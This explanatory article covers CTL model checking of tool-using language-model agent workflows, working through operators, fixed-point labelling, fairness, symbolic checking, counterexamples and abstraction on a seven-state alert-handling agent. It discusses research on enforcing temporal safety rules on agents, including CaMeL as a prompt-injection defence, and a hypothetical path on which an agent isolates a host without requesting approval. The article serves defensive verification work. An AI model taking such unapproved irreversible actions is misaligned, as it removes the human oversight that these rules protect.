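# CTL model checking of tool-using agent workflows and what finite abstraction loses

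## Agent workflows as transition systems, and what CTL says about them

Model checking decides whether a system meets a requirement by exhaustive computation on a finite model of it. The model is a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are possible steps. The requirement is a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program called a model checker computes the states in which the formula is true. If the starting state is not among them, the checker can usually print a counterexample, a path that violates the requirement. Hardware engineers and protocol designers have relied on the method for decades. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to run. Some state their requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), one of the oldest logics for this purpose.

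Pnueli (1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science, arguing that the prevalent notions of program correctness reduce to invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where something must eventually happen. Leslie Lamport, who attended a seminar on the subject about a year later, recalls in a note on his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* that he was sure temporal logic was "some kind of abstract nonsense". At first, using it meant proving programs correct by hand, which was slow and took ingenuity. Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Branching Time Temporal Logic*, replaced the proof with a calculation on a finite graph. Queille and Sifakis (1982) independently developed essentially the same method in *Specification and Verification of Concurrent Systems in CESAR*. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis,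 who shared the 2007 Turing Award for this work, write in their lecture *Model Checking* (2009) that the early reaction was mostly "confusion and disinterest".

### Tools, orchestrators and the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a language model with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating a tool call. The call is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The model only writes this text. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, sends the model its prompt, finds the call in the reply, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. In some designs, the model writes the whole plan in advance. In CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), a model writes the plan as a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter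 runs it. In either case, the agent workflow is the set of steps the agent can take, including tool calls, model calls, branches, loops and human approvals.

The order of an agent's steps matters for security. In *CaMeLoT*, which adds a model checker to CaMeL, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that security is a property of the entire execution and can't be settled by looking at any single step. Their main case is an agent that handles alerts in a security operations centre. It can isolate a host (cut a computer off from the network), and one policy reads: "Any isolation of a host requires Incident Response (IR) approval." The call that isolates workstation 17 looks the same whether or not somebody requested approval during the run, so a check that inspects only the current call and its arguments cannot tell the two cases apart. CaMeL's own policies are close to this kind of check.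 They are Python functions that examine one call at a time, together with information on where its arguments came from.

Many everyday rules have this shape. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the example of a call that breaks the rules only because the agent has not called the authentication tool first. Under the rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026), an agent may write to a resource only after reading it, and may make a given change at most once, even if it retries after an unclear response. Mistakes here can be serious because an agent's plan can have irreversible effects. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists misconfigured deployments, wrong medication recommendations and unauthorised payments among them.

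An orchestrator can enforce such rules during a run by keeping a list of past calls. For example, *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form a prefix of a sequence that the policy admits. A model checker covers every run that the model of the workflow allows, before any of them happens.

### The workflow as a graph

A transition system has a set S of states, an initial state s0 in S, and a relation R between states, where (s, t) ∈ R means that t can come directly after s. Requirements refer to atomic propositions, which are basic statements, such as "the host is being isolated", that are true or false in each state. A labelling function L assigns to every state the set of atomic propositions true there. A transition system with labels is also called a Kripke structure.

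A small example is an agent similar to but simpler than the alert-handling agent in *CaMeLoT*. It investigates an alert about a compromised computer, then isolates the computer with or without first requesting approval.

| State | What the agent is doing | Propositions true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | starting | none | s1 |
| s1 | gathering evidence | none | s1, s2, s5 |
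| s2 | requesting approval | asked | s3 |
| s3 | isolating the computer | isolate, asked | s4 |
| s4 | finished | done, asked | s4 |
| s5 | isolating the computer | isolate | s6 |
| s6 | finished | done | s6 |

From s1 the agent can gather more evidence, request approval, or go straight to isolation. The graph doesn't record what determines the choice, which in a real agent would be the language model's reply to the evidence, and it doesn't assign probabilities to the options. Computer scientists call such a choice nondeterministic. Nikolaou and colleagues treat loops in an agent's plan the same way. After each round, their model allows both another round and an exit, and it doesn't count the rounds.

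States s3 and s5 stand for the same action but are separate because of "asked", a history bit, which is a Boolean variable that becomes true when an event occurs and stays true. CTL has no operators for the past, so whether a formula is true at a state depends only on that state's labels and on what can follow. The state must therefore record any past event that matters to a requirement. Nikolaou and colleagues add history bits to their models for this purpose.

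*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) computes a similar fact from recorded runs. Its rule flags a destructive action with no earlier approval. An earlier call counts as approval if the tool's name contains a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "consent", unless the name starts with a read-only prefix such as "get_" or "list_". Both facts record that a call took place. "Asked" means that the agent requested approval, so it is true even if the answer was no.

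A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each step follows R. One path from s0 is s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, s4, s4 and so on. The computation tree, which gives the logic its name, shows all the paths from s0 at once, with a fork wherever a state has several successors. The tree is infinite even though the graph has only seven states, because the agent can repeat the loop at s1 any number of times.

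CTL paths must be infinite, but agent runs end. The standard remedy is to require every state to have at least one successor and to let a finished run repeat its last state forever, which is why s4 and s6 have arrows to themselves. Without the arrow from s6 to itself, no infinite path would go through s5. A statement about all paths from s0 would then not cover the unapproved isolation, and the workflow would pass the check for a rule that it breaks.

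### The operators of CTL

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the language in a few lines. Every atomic proposition is a formula. If f and g are formulas, so are ¬f (not f), f ∧ g (both), EX f, AX f, E[f U g] and A[f U g]. The first letter of a temporal operator ranges over paths, E for "on some path" and A for "on all paths", and the second concerns time along a path, X for "next" and U for "until". With s ⊨ f for "f is true at state s", the meanings are:

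- s ⊨ EX f if some t with (s, t) ∈ R has t ⊨ f. For AX f, every such t must.
- s ⊨ E[f U g] if some path x0, x1, x2, … with x0 = s has a position i ≥ 0 where xi ⊨ g, and xj ⊨ f for every j < i. For A[f U g], every path from s must have such a position, though it may come at a different point on each.

The other four operators are abbreviations. EF f is E[true U f] and AF f is A[true U f], where F stands for "at some point, now or later". EG f is ¬AF ¬f and AG f is ¬EF ¬f, where G stands for "at every point from now on". As usual, f → g means "if f, then g".

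| Formula | Reading at a state of the workflow |
|---|---|
| EX isolate | the next step can be the isolation |
| AX isolate | the next step has to be the isolation |
| EF asked | the agent can reach a state where it has requested approval |
| AF asked | whatever the agent does, it reaches such a state |
| EG ¬isolate | the agent can go on forever without isolating the computer |
| AG ¬isolate | the agent will never isolate the computer |
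| E[¬isolate U asked] | the agent can get to an approval request with no isolation before it |
| A[¬isolate U asked] | every path gets to an approval request, with no isolation before it |

At state s1, all four E formulas are true and all four A formulas are false. EG ¬isolate is true there only because of the loop, which lets the agent gather evidence forever. Either the loop or the direct step to s5 is enough to make AF asked false.

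CTL operators can be nested, and most useful rules require nesting. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote the rule AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) for their security agent, where ∨ means "or". Whenever the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve or escalate the incident. Another of their rules, AG(scan → AX ¬isolate), forbids isolation immediately after the agent scans an attachment.

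Nikolaou and colleagues express "confirm the host before isolating it" as A[¬isolate U confirmed], where "confirmed" is a history bit. By the definition of "until" above, this formula also requires every path to reach a state where "confirmed" is true. An agent that finds a false alarm and stops without touching the host would violate it, even though the agent never isolated a host too early. AG(isolate → confirmed) avoids this problem because it requires "confirmed" to be true only in states where "isolate" is true. The difference doesn't matter in their scenario, since another of their rules, AF isolate, already requires an isolation on every path.

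### Three requirements, and two kinds of property

Three formulas cover most of what one would want to ask about the seven-state workflow.

**AG(isolate → asked)** means that whenever the agent is isolating the computer, it has already requested approval. This is a weaker version of the host-isolation policy from *CaMeLoT*, which requires that approval has been given. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one of their rules as human approval before strong action, but its formula also tests only whether the agent has called the tool that requests approval.

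**AF done.** The agent finishes, whatever happens along the way.

**AG EF done** holds if the agent can still finish from every state it can reach. A workflow fails this if it can reach a dead end, such as a state that waits for a confirmation no tool can supply. Emerson and colleagues give the classic formula of this form, AG EF start, for a system that an operator can always restart.

The workflow violates AG(isolate → asked) at s5 and violates AF done through the loop at s1, but it satisfies AG EF done.

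The approval rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run. Here, the run s0, s1, s5 violates the rule whatever the agent does afterwards. AF done is a liveness property, which Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, describe as the assertion that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. No finite run can violate AF done, because even after a thousand rounds of evidence-gathering the agent might still finish in the next few steps. Only the infinite run that never leaves s1 violates it.

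Someone with a complete log of an agent's calls can therefore establish that the agent broke the approval rule, but can never establish from the log of a still-running agent that it broke AF done. In practice, people replace the liveness property with a safety property that is close enough. One option is a deadline such as "done within fifty calls", which has visibly failed if the agent is still working at call fifty-one. Another is to require certain actions before the agent finishes. *MENTOR* (2026), a layer between an agent and its tools that enforces temporal rules during the run, has a class of requirements that the agent must meet before it declares itself done. The agent breaks such a rule as soon as it declares itself done without meeting the requirement.

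The swap changes the meaning, though. One policy in *CaMeLoT* requires the agent to resolve an incident ticket or escalate it before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues treat this as a liveness property, meaning that an open ticket must eventually close. If an agent opens a ticket and then gathers evidence forever, it violates that property, but it complies with the literal English policy because it never finishes.

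AG EF done is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because those terms classify requirements on single runs. Refuting it requires a reachable state from which no continuation leads to "done", and a single run, even an infinite one, shows only the continuation the agent took.

### Where CTL and LTL part

The main alternative to CTL is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same X, F, G and U but no E or A. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do. The first two requirements can be expressed in either logic. AG(isolate → asked) becomes G(isolate → asked) in LTL, and AF done becomes F done.

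AG EF done has no LTL equivalent, as the seven-state workflow shows. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to it. The workflow satisfies AG EF done, so φ is true of all its paths from s0, including the one that goes to s1 and stays there forever. If we delete the arrows from s1 to s2 and from s1 to s5, that path is the only one left from s0, so the reduced workflow still satisfies φ. But the agent can no longer finish, so AG EF done is false, which contradicts the equivalence. In general, removing behaviour from a system can't falsify an LTL formula, but it can falsify a claim that some option exists. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, use the same argument for the simpler formula EF p.

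Some properties can be expressed in LTL but not in CTL. One is FG p, "eventually always p", which requires every path to reach a point from which p always holds. The obvious CTL candidate, AF AG p, is too strong. Suppose an agent watches a mailbox and can either keep watching forever or, at any time, send one message and stop. Every run contains at most one message, so every run satisfies "eventually always not sending". But if the agent watches forever, it can still send a message at every step, so it never reaches a state from which sending is impossible, and AF AG ¬send is false. Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to FG p.

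The same limitation affects assumptions. In LTL, a single formula can express "if the agent does not gather evidence forever, then it finishes". CTL cannot in general express that something eventually happens on all paths that meet such a condition. Clarke and colleagues got round this by restricting A and E to paths on which certain states recur infinitely often.

Researchers have long argued over whether branching-time or linear-time logic is better. Vardi, in *Branching vs. Linear Time* (2001), called CTL "unintuitive and hard to use", and the mailbox example gives some idea of why. Emerson and Halpern thought linear-time logic was generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where one mostly cares about what holds on all paths, but they saw a need for branching time when a specification must guarantee that alternatives exist. The choice may make only a modest difference in practice.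 Boker and Shaulian, in *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL* (2018), note that nobody had found an algorithm to decide which LTL formulas have a CTL equivalent, but they also cite the view that the vast majority of properties used in practice can be expressed in both logics.

The agent literature so far fits that view. *MENTOR* uses LTL, and *LEANGUARD* defines its policy language through LTL. Nikolaou and colleagues use CTL but remark that a linear logic would have been sufficient for their examples. This is true of all seven of their security rules, but not of some requirements that their system can extract from a user's prompt by filling in templates. LTL cannot express the template EF(call_a), which means "some execution reaches a", or the template AG(call_a → EF(call_b)), which means "after a, b remains possible".

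## How the labelling algorithm computes a verdict

A program can decide the formula AG EF done by marking the states of a finite graph, even though the formula is about infinitely many infinite paths. This works because every part of a CTL formula that begins with A or E is either true or false at each state. The program first marks the states where EF done is true, then treats EF done as an atomic proposition when it evaluates the outer AG.

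Clarke and colleagues set out the procedure in their 1986 paper. The algorithm works through the subformulas from shortest to longest, starting with the atomic propositions, whose states it can read off the model. It adds each subformula to the label of every state where that subformula is true. The workflow passes if the initial state's label ends up including the whole formula. This method doesn't work for an LTL formula such as FG p, because its inner part, G p, is true or false of a path rather than of a state.

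### Reducing CTL to three operators

The program needs a rule for each operator. Negation and conjunction are easy. The states where ¬f is true are those without the label f, and the states where f ∧ g is true are those with both labels. Of the temporal operators, EX, EU (the "until" of E[f U g]) and EG are enough, because the others reduce to them:

| Formula | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| AX f | ¬EX ¬f |
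| EF f | E[true U f] |
| AF f | ¬EG ¬f |
| AG f | ¬EF ¬f |
| A[f U g] | ¬EG ¬g ∧ ¬E[¬g U (¬f ∧ ¬g)] |

The last line covers the two ways a path can violate "f until g". Either g never becomes true, or the path reaches a state where f is false before g has become true. In general, the reduction turns a requirement on all paths into a search for a path that breaks it.

EX needs only one operation on the graph. For a set of states Z, let pre∃(Z) be the set of states with at least one successor in Z. In the seven-state workflow, pre∃({s5}) is {s1}, and pre∃({s6}) is {s5, s6}, which includes s6 because s6 has an arrow to itself. If f is true in exactly the states of Z, then EX f is true in exactly the states of pre∃(Z).

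The matching operation for AX is pre∀(Z), the set of states whose successors all lie in Z. The set pre∀({s5}) is empty because the agent can also go from s1 to s2 or stay at s1.

### Equations for "eventually" and "always"

EX and AX concern a single step, but "eventually" and "always" have no limit on the number of steps. An equation can define these unbounded operators in terms of single steps. For example, EF p is true at a state if p is already true there or EF p is true at some successor. So the set Z of states where EF p is true satisfies Z = p ∨ EX Z, where each formula stands for the set of states that satisfy it.

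The equation is circular, since Z is on both sides. A solution is a fixed point, a set that the update rule on the right-hand side leaves unchanged. There can be several, so a definition has to specify which one it means. The notation μZ stands for the least fixed point, which is contained in all the others, and νZ for the greatest, which contains all the others. The operators are then:

- EF p = μZ.(p ∨ EX Z)
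- E[p U q] = μZ.(q ∨ (p ∧ EX Z))
- AF p = μZ.(p ∨ AX Z)
- EG p = νZ.(p ∧ EX Z)
- AG p = νZ.(p ∧ AX Z)

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, build their whole method on equations of this kind.

The choice between least and greatest solutions matters even in the small workflow. The equation for AF done is Z = done ∨ AX Z. Every solution contains s4 and s6, where "done" is true. It must then contain s3 and s5, which lead only to those two states, and s2, which leads only to s3. But s1 can be either in or out of Z because it is one of its own successors. Leaving it out gives it a successor outside Z, while including it puts all its successors in Z. State s0 is in Z exactly when s1 is. The equation therefore has exactly two solutions, {s2, s3, s4, s5, s6} and the set of all seven states.

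The larger solution is wrong because it would make AF done true at s1 on the grounds that AF done is true at the next state, which may be s1 again. "Eventually" means after some finite number of steps, and an agent that gathers evidence forever never finishes. The least fixed point contains only states that qualify without this circular reasoning.

Circular support is correct for "always". The equation for EG ¬done, Z = ¬done ∧ EX Z, also has two solutions, the empty set and {s0, s1}. The greatest solution, {s0, s1}, is the right one, because the path that stays at s1 avoids "done" forever, whereas the empty set would mean that no path does. The arrow from s1 to itself keeps s1 in this solution and lets the path continue forever.

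### Why the computation stops

To find the least fixed point, the program starts with the empty set and applies the update τ repeatedly until the set stops changing. For the greatest, it starts with the set of all states. Both computations rely on τ being monotone, which means that if X ⊆ Y, then τ(X) ⊆ τ(Y). All five updates above are monotone, because adding states to Z can't remove a state from pre∃(Z) or pre∀(Z), and taking the union or intersection with a fixed set preserves monotonicity.

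The empty set is contained in τ(∅). Applying τ to both sides gives τ(∅) ⊆ τ(τ(∅)), and so on, so the sets only grow. In a graph with n states, a set can grow at most n times, so after at most n rounds the program has a set that τ leaves unchanged. (It may need one more round to notice.)

This fixed point is also the least one. Suppose W is any fixed point. The empty set is contained in W, so τ(∅) is contained in τ(W), which is W. Repeating the step shows that every set in the sequence, including the last, is contained in W. The argument for the greatest fixed point reverses the inclusions and uses a shrinking sequence of sets.

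Knaster and Tarski proved more generally that a monotone update on the subsets of any set, finite or infinite, has a least and a greatest fixed point. If the set of states is finite, the rounds are also guaranteed to end. Without monotonicity, an update may have no fixed point. For example, an update that replaces Z by its complement has none, and a program applying it would alternate forever between the empty set and the set of all states. Burch and colleagues exclude such updates with a syntactic rule that the variable Z must appear under an even number of negations.

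The least fixed point matches the intended meanings of EF and AF. For EF p, the set after k rounds contains exactly the states from which some path reaches p in at most k − 1 steps. For AF p, if a state is never added to the set, then p is false there and at least one successor is also never added, because otherwise the state would have been added. The same is true of that successor, and so on, which gives an infinite path that never reaches p.

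### The three requirements, round by round

The approval rule AG(isolate → asked) becomes ¬EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked). The program works through its subformulas:

| Subformula | States where it is true |
|---|---|
| isolate | s3, s5 |
| asked | s2, s3, s4 |
| ¬asked | s0, s1, s5, s6 |
| isolate ∧ ¬asked | s5 |
| EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked) | s0, s1, s5 |
| ¬EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked) | s2, s3, s4, s6 |

Only the EF line takes several rounds. The first round gives {s5}. The second adds s1, which has an arrow to s5, and the third adds s0, which has an arrow to s1. The fourth changes nothing. Since s0 is in the set, the workflow violates the rule.

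The rounds also give the counterexample. The algorithm added s0 to the set because of its successor s1, and s1 because of its successor s5. Following these successors from s0 gives s0, s1, s5, which is a shortest path to an unapproved isolation.

The rule is true at s6 even though any run that reaches s6 has already broken it. AG covers only the present and the future, and the agent isolates nothing more from s6 onward. This does not make the verdict wrong, because the verdict is the label of s0.

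For AF done, the program can either compute the least fixed point directly or compute EG ¬done and take the complement. The two computations mirror each other:

| Round | AF done (grows) | EG ¬done (shrinks) |
|---|---|---|
| start | no states | all states |
| 1 | s4, s6 | s0, s1, s2, s3, s5 |
| 2 | s3, s4, s5, s6 | s0, s1, s2 |
| 3 | s2, s3, s4, s5, s6 | s0, s1 |
| 4 | no change | no change |

AF done is false at s0 and s1. State s1 never enters the growing set because it is one of its own successors. A program can build the counterexample from the set for EG ¬done. Each state in that set has a successor in the set, so the program can start at s0 and keep choosing such successors, which gives the path s0, s1, s1, s1 and so on.

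AG EF done needs two nested computations. The inner one, for EF done, starts with {s4, s6} and grows to {s3, s4, s5, s6}. The third round adds s1 and s2, and the fourth adds s0. This time s1 is added because EX requires only one successor already in the set, and s5 is one. EF done is therefore true in all seven states. The outer computation, for AG, starts with all seven states and removes none, so AG EF done is also true in every state.

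### Fairness constraints

AF done fails only because of the path that stays at s1 forever. An engineer who considers that path unrealistic can exclude it with a fairness constraint. Suppose the atomic proposition "gathering" is true only at s1, and the constraint requires ¬gathering to be true infinitely often along the path. Since this agent can't return to s1 once it has left, the constraint amounts to assuming that it eventually leaves. Whether that assumption is justified depends on the language model, and the algorithm can't check it.

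Clarke and colleagues add fairness assumptions to the model as a list of sets of states, G1 to Gk. A path is fair if it visits each of these sets infinitely often, and the path quantifiers A and E range only over fair paths.

To find fair paths, the algorithm divides the graph into strongly connected components. Two states belong to the same component if each can be reached from the other. An infinite path through a finite graph must visit some states infinitely often, and those states lie in a single component because they can all reach one another. Conversely, a component is fair if it has at least one arrow inside it and contains a state from every fairness set, because a path can then circle through the component and visit each set infinitely often. A fair path starts at a state exactly when some path leads from that state to a fair component.

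In the seven-state workflow, each state is its own component because the agent never returns to a state after leaving it. Only s1, s4 and s6 have arrows to themselves, so every infinite path eventually stays in one of those three. The constraint makes {s4} and {s6} fair and {s1} unfair.

To decide EG ¬done over fair paths, the algorithm deletes s4 and s6, the states where "done" is true, and looks for fair components in what is left. The only remaining component that can hold an infinite path is {s1}, which isn't fair. EG ¬done is therefore false everywhere, and its negation, AF done, is true at all seven states, including s0.

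Burch and colleagues obtain the same result without computing components. For constraints c1 to ck, they define EG f over fair paths as the greatest fixed point

νZ.(f ∧ EX E[f U (Z ∧ c1)] ∧ … ∧ EX E[f U (Z ∧ ck)]).

A state stays in Z only if, for each constraint, some path from it leads in one or more steps to a state of Z where the constraint is true, with f true along the way. For EG ¬done with the single constraint ¬gathering, the rounds again produce {s0, s1, s2, s3, s5}, {s0, s1, s2} and {s0, s1}. The ordinary computation stopped there, but this one continues to the empty set because neither s0 nor s1 can reach, in one or more steps, a state of {s0, s1} where the agent isn't gathering evidence.

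The approval rule still fails under the fairness constraint, because the path s0, s1, s5, s6, s6, ... is fair and the agent isolates the computer on it without first asking. AG EF done remains true, since all seven states can reach "done" along a fair path.

If no path satisfies the fairness constraints, every statement about all fair paths is true, which makes checking such statements worthless. For example, if an engineer required both "gathering" and "done" to be true infinitely often, no path in this workflow would be fair, so AG isolate and AG ¬isolate would both pass. An engineer can easily catch this by checking that EG true holds over fair paths at the initial state, which means that at least one fair path starts there.

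Clarke and colleagues needed fairness for their main example, the alternating bit protocol. It sends messages over a channel that can lose or garble them, and the sender retransmits until it receives an acknowledgement. Their model had 251 states. The checker first rejected all three requirements, which together mean that sending and receiving alternate and that each message arrives as sent. They failed because the model included infinite paths on which the channel destroys every retransmission. Once Clarke and colleagues restricted the check to paths that return to the initial state infinitely often, the protocol passed.

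Systems with several processes, such as agents that run side by side, raise a similar problem. If the model allows any process to take the next step, it also contains paths on which one process never runs. Clarke and colleagues discuss three conditions that exclude such paths. Impartiality requires every process to run infinitely often. Justice requires this only of processes that are always able to run from some point on. Fairness, in their narrow sense, requires it of every process that is infinitely often able to run. Their program handled impartiality and justice, but they only sketched the changes needed for narrow fairness, which requires paired constraints of the form "if p is true infinitely often, then so is q".

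### Running time and the number of states

A program that recomputed the whole set in every round might go through all the arrows as many times as there are states. Clarke and colleagues' algorithm avoids this. For E[f U g], it starts from the states where g is true and follows arrows backwards through states where f is true, visiting each state once. For A[f U g], it uses a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another, and keeps a list of the states on the current path. If the search returns to a state on that list, it has found a cycle on which g never becomes true, so the formula is false there. For AF done, a search from s0 moves to s1 and, if it tries the loop first, finds on the next step that the formula is false.

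With these searches, the time to check a formula f is at most proportional to length(f) × (|S| + |R|), where length(f) is the number of operators and operands in f, |S| is the number of states, and |R| is the number of arrows. The seven-state workflow has nine arrows, so |S| + |R| is 16. Doubling the length of the formula or the size of the graph doubles the bound. Adding p fairness constraints multiplies the bound by p.

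CTL's restricted grammar makes this speed possible. Clarke and colleagues proved that model checking is PSPACE-complete for CTL*, which allows any linear-time formula after A or E. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and none has a known polynomial-time algorithm.

Even with the linear bound, large systems can still be impractical to check, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system being described. Each Boolean variable can double the number of states, so ten history bits can multiply it by 1,024. Adding parallel agents also multiplies it. Two independent copies of the seven-state agent have 7 × 7 = 49 combined states, five copies have 16,807, and ten have 282,475,249. This is called the state explosion problem. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues thought their technique would be useful for systems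 with no more than a few thousand global states.

### Symbolic model checking

Burch and colleagues represent sets of states without listing the states individually. They encode each state as a row of bits and describe a set by a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the rows in the set. A short formula can describe a very large set. For example, the formula "agent 1 is not at s5" describes six sevenths of all combined states, however many other agents there are.

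They store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant developed in 1986. A diagram resembles a flowchart in which each node tests one variable, with one exit for true and one for false, and every route ends in "true" or "false". All routes test the variables in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once. For a fixed order, each Boolean function has exactly one diagram. Equal sets therefore have the same diagram, so a program can tell at once whether a round has changed anything.

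Suppose three bits encode the state of each of ten agents. A diagram can pick out the combined states in which no agent is at s5 by testing the first agent's three bits, then the second's, and so on. This takes at most thirty nodes, although the set contains 6^10, or about 60 million, combined states.

The graph's arrows, given by the relation R, can be written in the same format as a formula R(v, v′), where v stands for the variables in the current state and v′ for the same variables in the next state. EX f is then ∃v′.(f(v′) ∧ R(v, v′)), which means "there is a next state where f is true". The fixed-point equations don't change, but a program can compute EX f with operations on diagrams, which finds the predecessors of a whole set of states at once.

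Burch and colleagues tested the method on a simple processor pipeline that reads numbers from registers, performs an operation on them and writes back the result. With four registers of 12 bits each, the model had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version whose only operation was exclusive-or, the diagram of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation. The number of nodes grew only linearly with the width of the registers.

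The size of the decision diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables. Consider the statement that at least one of ten agents is isolating a computer without approval, with two variables per agent, "isolating" and "unapproved". If the diagram tests each agent's two variables together, it needs only 20 nodes. If it tests all ten "isolating" variables first, it needs more than two thousand, because it must have a separate path for each combination of isolating agents before it tests the approvals.

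For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagrams small. The pipeline results were good because little information passed from one bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues warn that a multiplication instruction would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable, and say that the method doesn't improve the worst case. They also tried to reduce the number of rounds by computing which states are reachable in one step, then in two, four, eight and so on. This can make the number of rounds logarithmic, but the intermediate diagrams are often too large to be practical.

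Developers soon built the method into general tools. One of the first was SMV, developed at Carnegie Mellon. Researchers now apply its descendant nuXmv, among other checkers, to agent plans.

### What a counterexample looks like

The approval rule failed because of a finite path, and `AF done` failed because of an infinite one. A checker can still print the infinite path because it is a finite stem, s0, followed by a cycle, s1, that repeats forever. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) describes this stem and cycle as the typical form. In a finite graph, if any infinite path violates "eventually p", some path of this form does too, since a long enough path must return to a state it has already visited.

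SMV finds such paths with an algorithm that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe in *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking*. To refute a formula about all paths, the algorithm looks for a path that witnesses the formula's negation, so a counterexample to AF done is a witness for EG ¬done. With fairness constraints, the cycle must visit every constraint. The algorithm saves the sets from the last round of the fixed-point computation and uses them to extend the path to the nearest constraint, then to the next nearest, until it has visited them all and can try to close the cycle.

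The result isn't always the shortest counterexample, and finding a shortest fair one is NP-hard. Suppose that every state in a graph of n states has its own fairness constraint. A fair cycle must then visit all n states, so a counterexample of length n exists only if some cycle visits each state exactly once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

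A single path is enough to refute any CTL formula that has an LTL equivalent, because a system violates an LTL formula if any one of its paths does, regardless of the other paths. All seven security rules that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for their alert-handling agent have LTL equivalents. When AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) fails, for example, the counterexample is a path on which the agent opens a ticket and then enters a cycle where it neither resolves nor escalates the incident.

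Other formulas take more than one path to refute, even if they contain only A operators. For example, AG ¬(isolate ∧ asked) ∨ AG ¬(isolate ∧ ¬asked) means that either the agent never isolates a computer after asking or it never isolates one without asking. The seven-state workflow violates this formula, but refuting it takes both s0, s1, s2, s3 and s0, s1, s5, because no single path contains both kinds of isolation.

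The agent that watches a mailbox violates AF AG ¬send in a similar way. The counterexample is a tree containing the path on which the agent watches forever, and from every state on that path a branch leads to a state where the agent sends the message.

*Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) showed that tree-like structures are the general form of counterexample for ACTL, the part of CTL whose formulas use only A operators once all negations stand directly before atomic propositions. Some failures can be shown with a single path, but *On ACTL Formulas Having Linear Counterexamples* (Leone and colleagues, 2001) reports that determining whether a given failure in a given model has a single-path counterexample is NP-hard. Deciding whether a formula always has one when it fails is PSPACE-hard. But the paper also identifies a set of formula templates that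 guarantee a single-path counterexample, which a program can compute in polynomial time.

AG EF done is outside ACTL because it contains an E, and its failures are even harder to display. If the workflow had an eighth state, s7, whose only arrow led back to itself, and an arrow from s2 to s7, AG EF done would fail at s0. A checker could print the path s0, s1, s2, s7, but the reader would still have to verify that no path from s7 leads to "done". That is easy here, with only s7 to check, but in a larger model it could mean inspecting thousands of states.

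Shoham defined annotated counterexamples for all of CTL in a master's thesis at the Technion. The method treats model checking as a game on a board of states and subformulas, and extracts a minimal part of the board that is sufficient to explain the failure.

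## What a verdict on the finite model proves about the system

The labelling algorithm checks whether a formula holds in a seven-state graph. A running agent has far more states, because its prompt, variables and the computers it works on can all differ from one visit to s1 to the next. Whether a verdict on the graph also holds for the agent depends on how the graph's arrows and labels relate to the agent's real steps, and on whether the formula is about all paths or some path.

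### Merging states

Suppose the program running the workflow counts rounds of evidence-gathering. The counter starts at 0, becomes 1 when the agent enters s1, goes up by 1 with each further round, and resets to 0 when the agent leaves s1. At s1, the program allows another round only if the counter is below 3, but it allows an approval request at any count. A developer has written an emergency branch, the arrow from s1 to s5, which isolates the computer without approval if the counter is above 3. This branch is dead code because the counter never exceeds 3.

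A real state is now a pair such as (s1, 2). If the counter variable can hold any value from 0 to 4, there are 7 × 5 = 35 pairs. The program can reach only seven of them: (s0, 0), (s1, 1), (s1, 2), (s1, 3), (s2, 0), (s3, 0) and (s4, 0).

Ignoring the counter gives back the original graph. In general, an abstraction map h sends every real state s in S to an abstract state h(s) in a smaller set Ŝ. In this case, h(s1, 2) = s1. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use the map to define the abstract transition relation R̂:

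The pair (a, b) is in R̂ if and only if there are real states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and (s, t) ∈ R.

An abstract state is initial if h maps one of the program's initial states to it. The step from (s1, 1) to (s1, 2) becomes an arrow from s1 to itself. The step from (s1, 4) to (s5, 0) becomes an arrow from s1 to s5, even though the program never reaches (s1, 4). The definition includes unreachable states because working out which states are reachable is often the part of the check that needs the most computation.

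Abstraction is meant to avoid building the full relation R, which may be too large, so Clarke, Grumberg and Long construct an approximation of R̂ from the program text. They replace each basic operation, such as an addition or a comparison, with an abstract version and then combine the results. The approximation contains every arrow in R̂ but may also contain extra ones.

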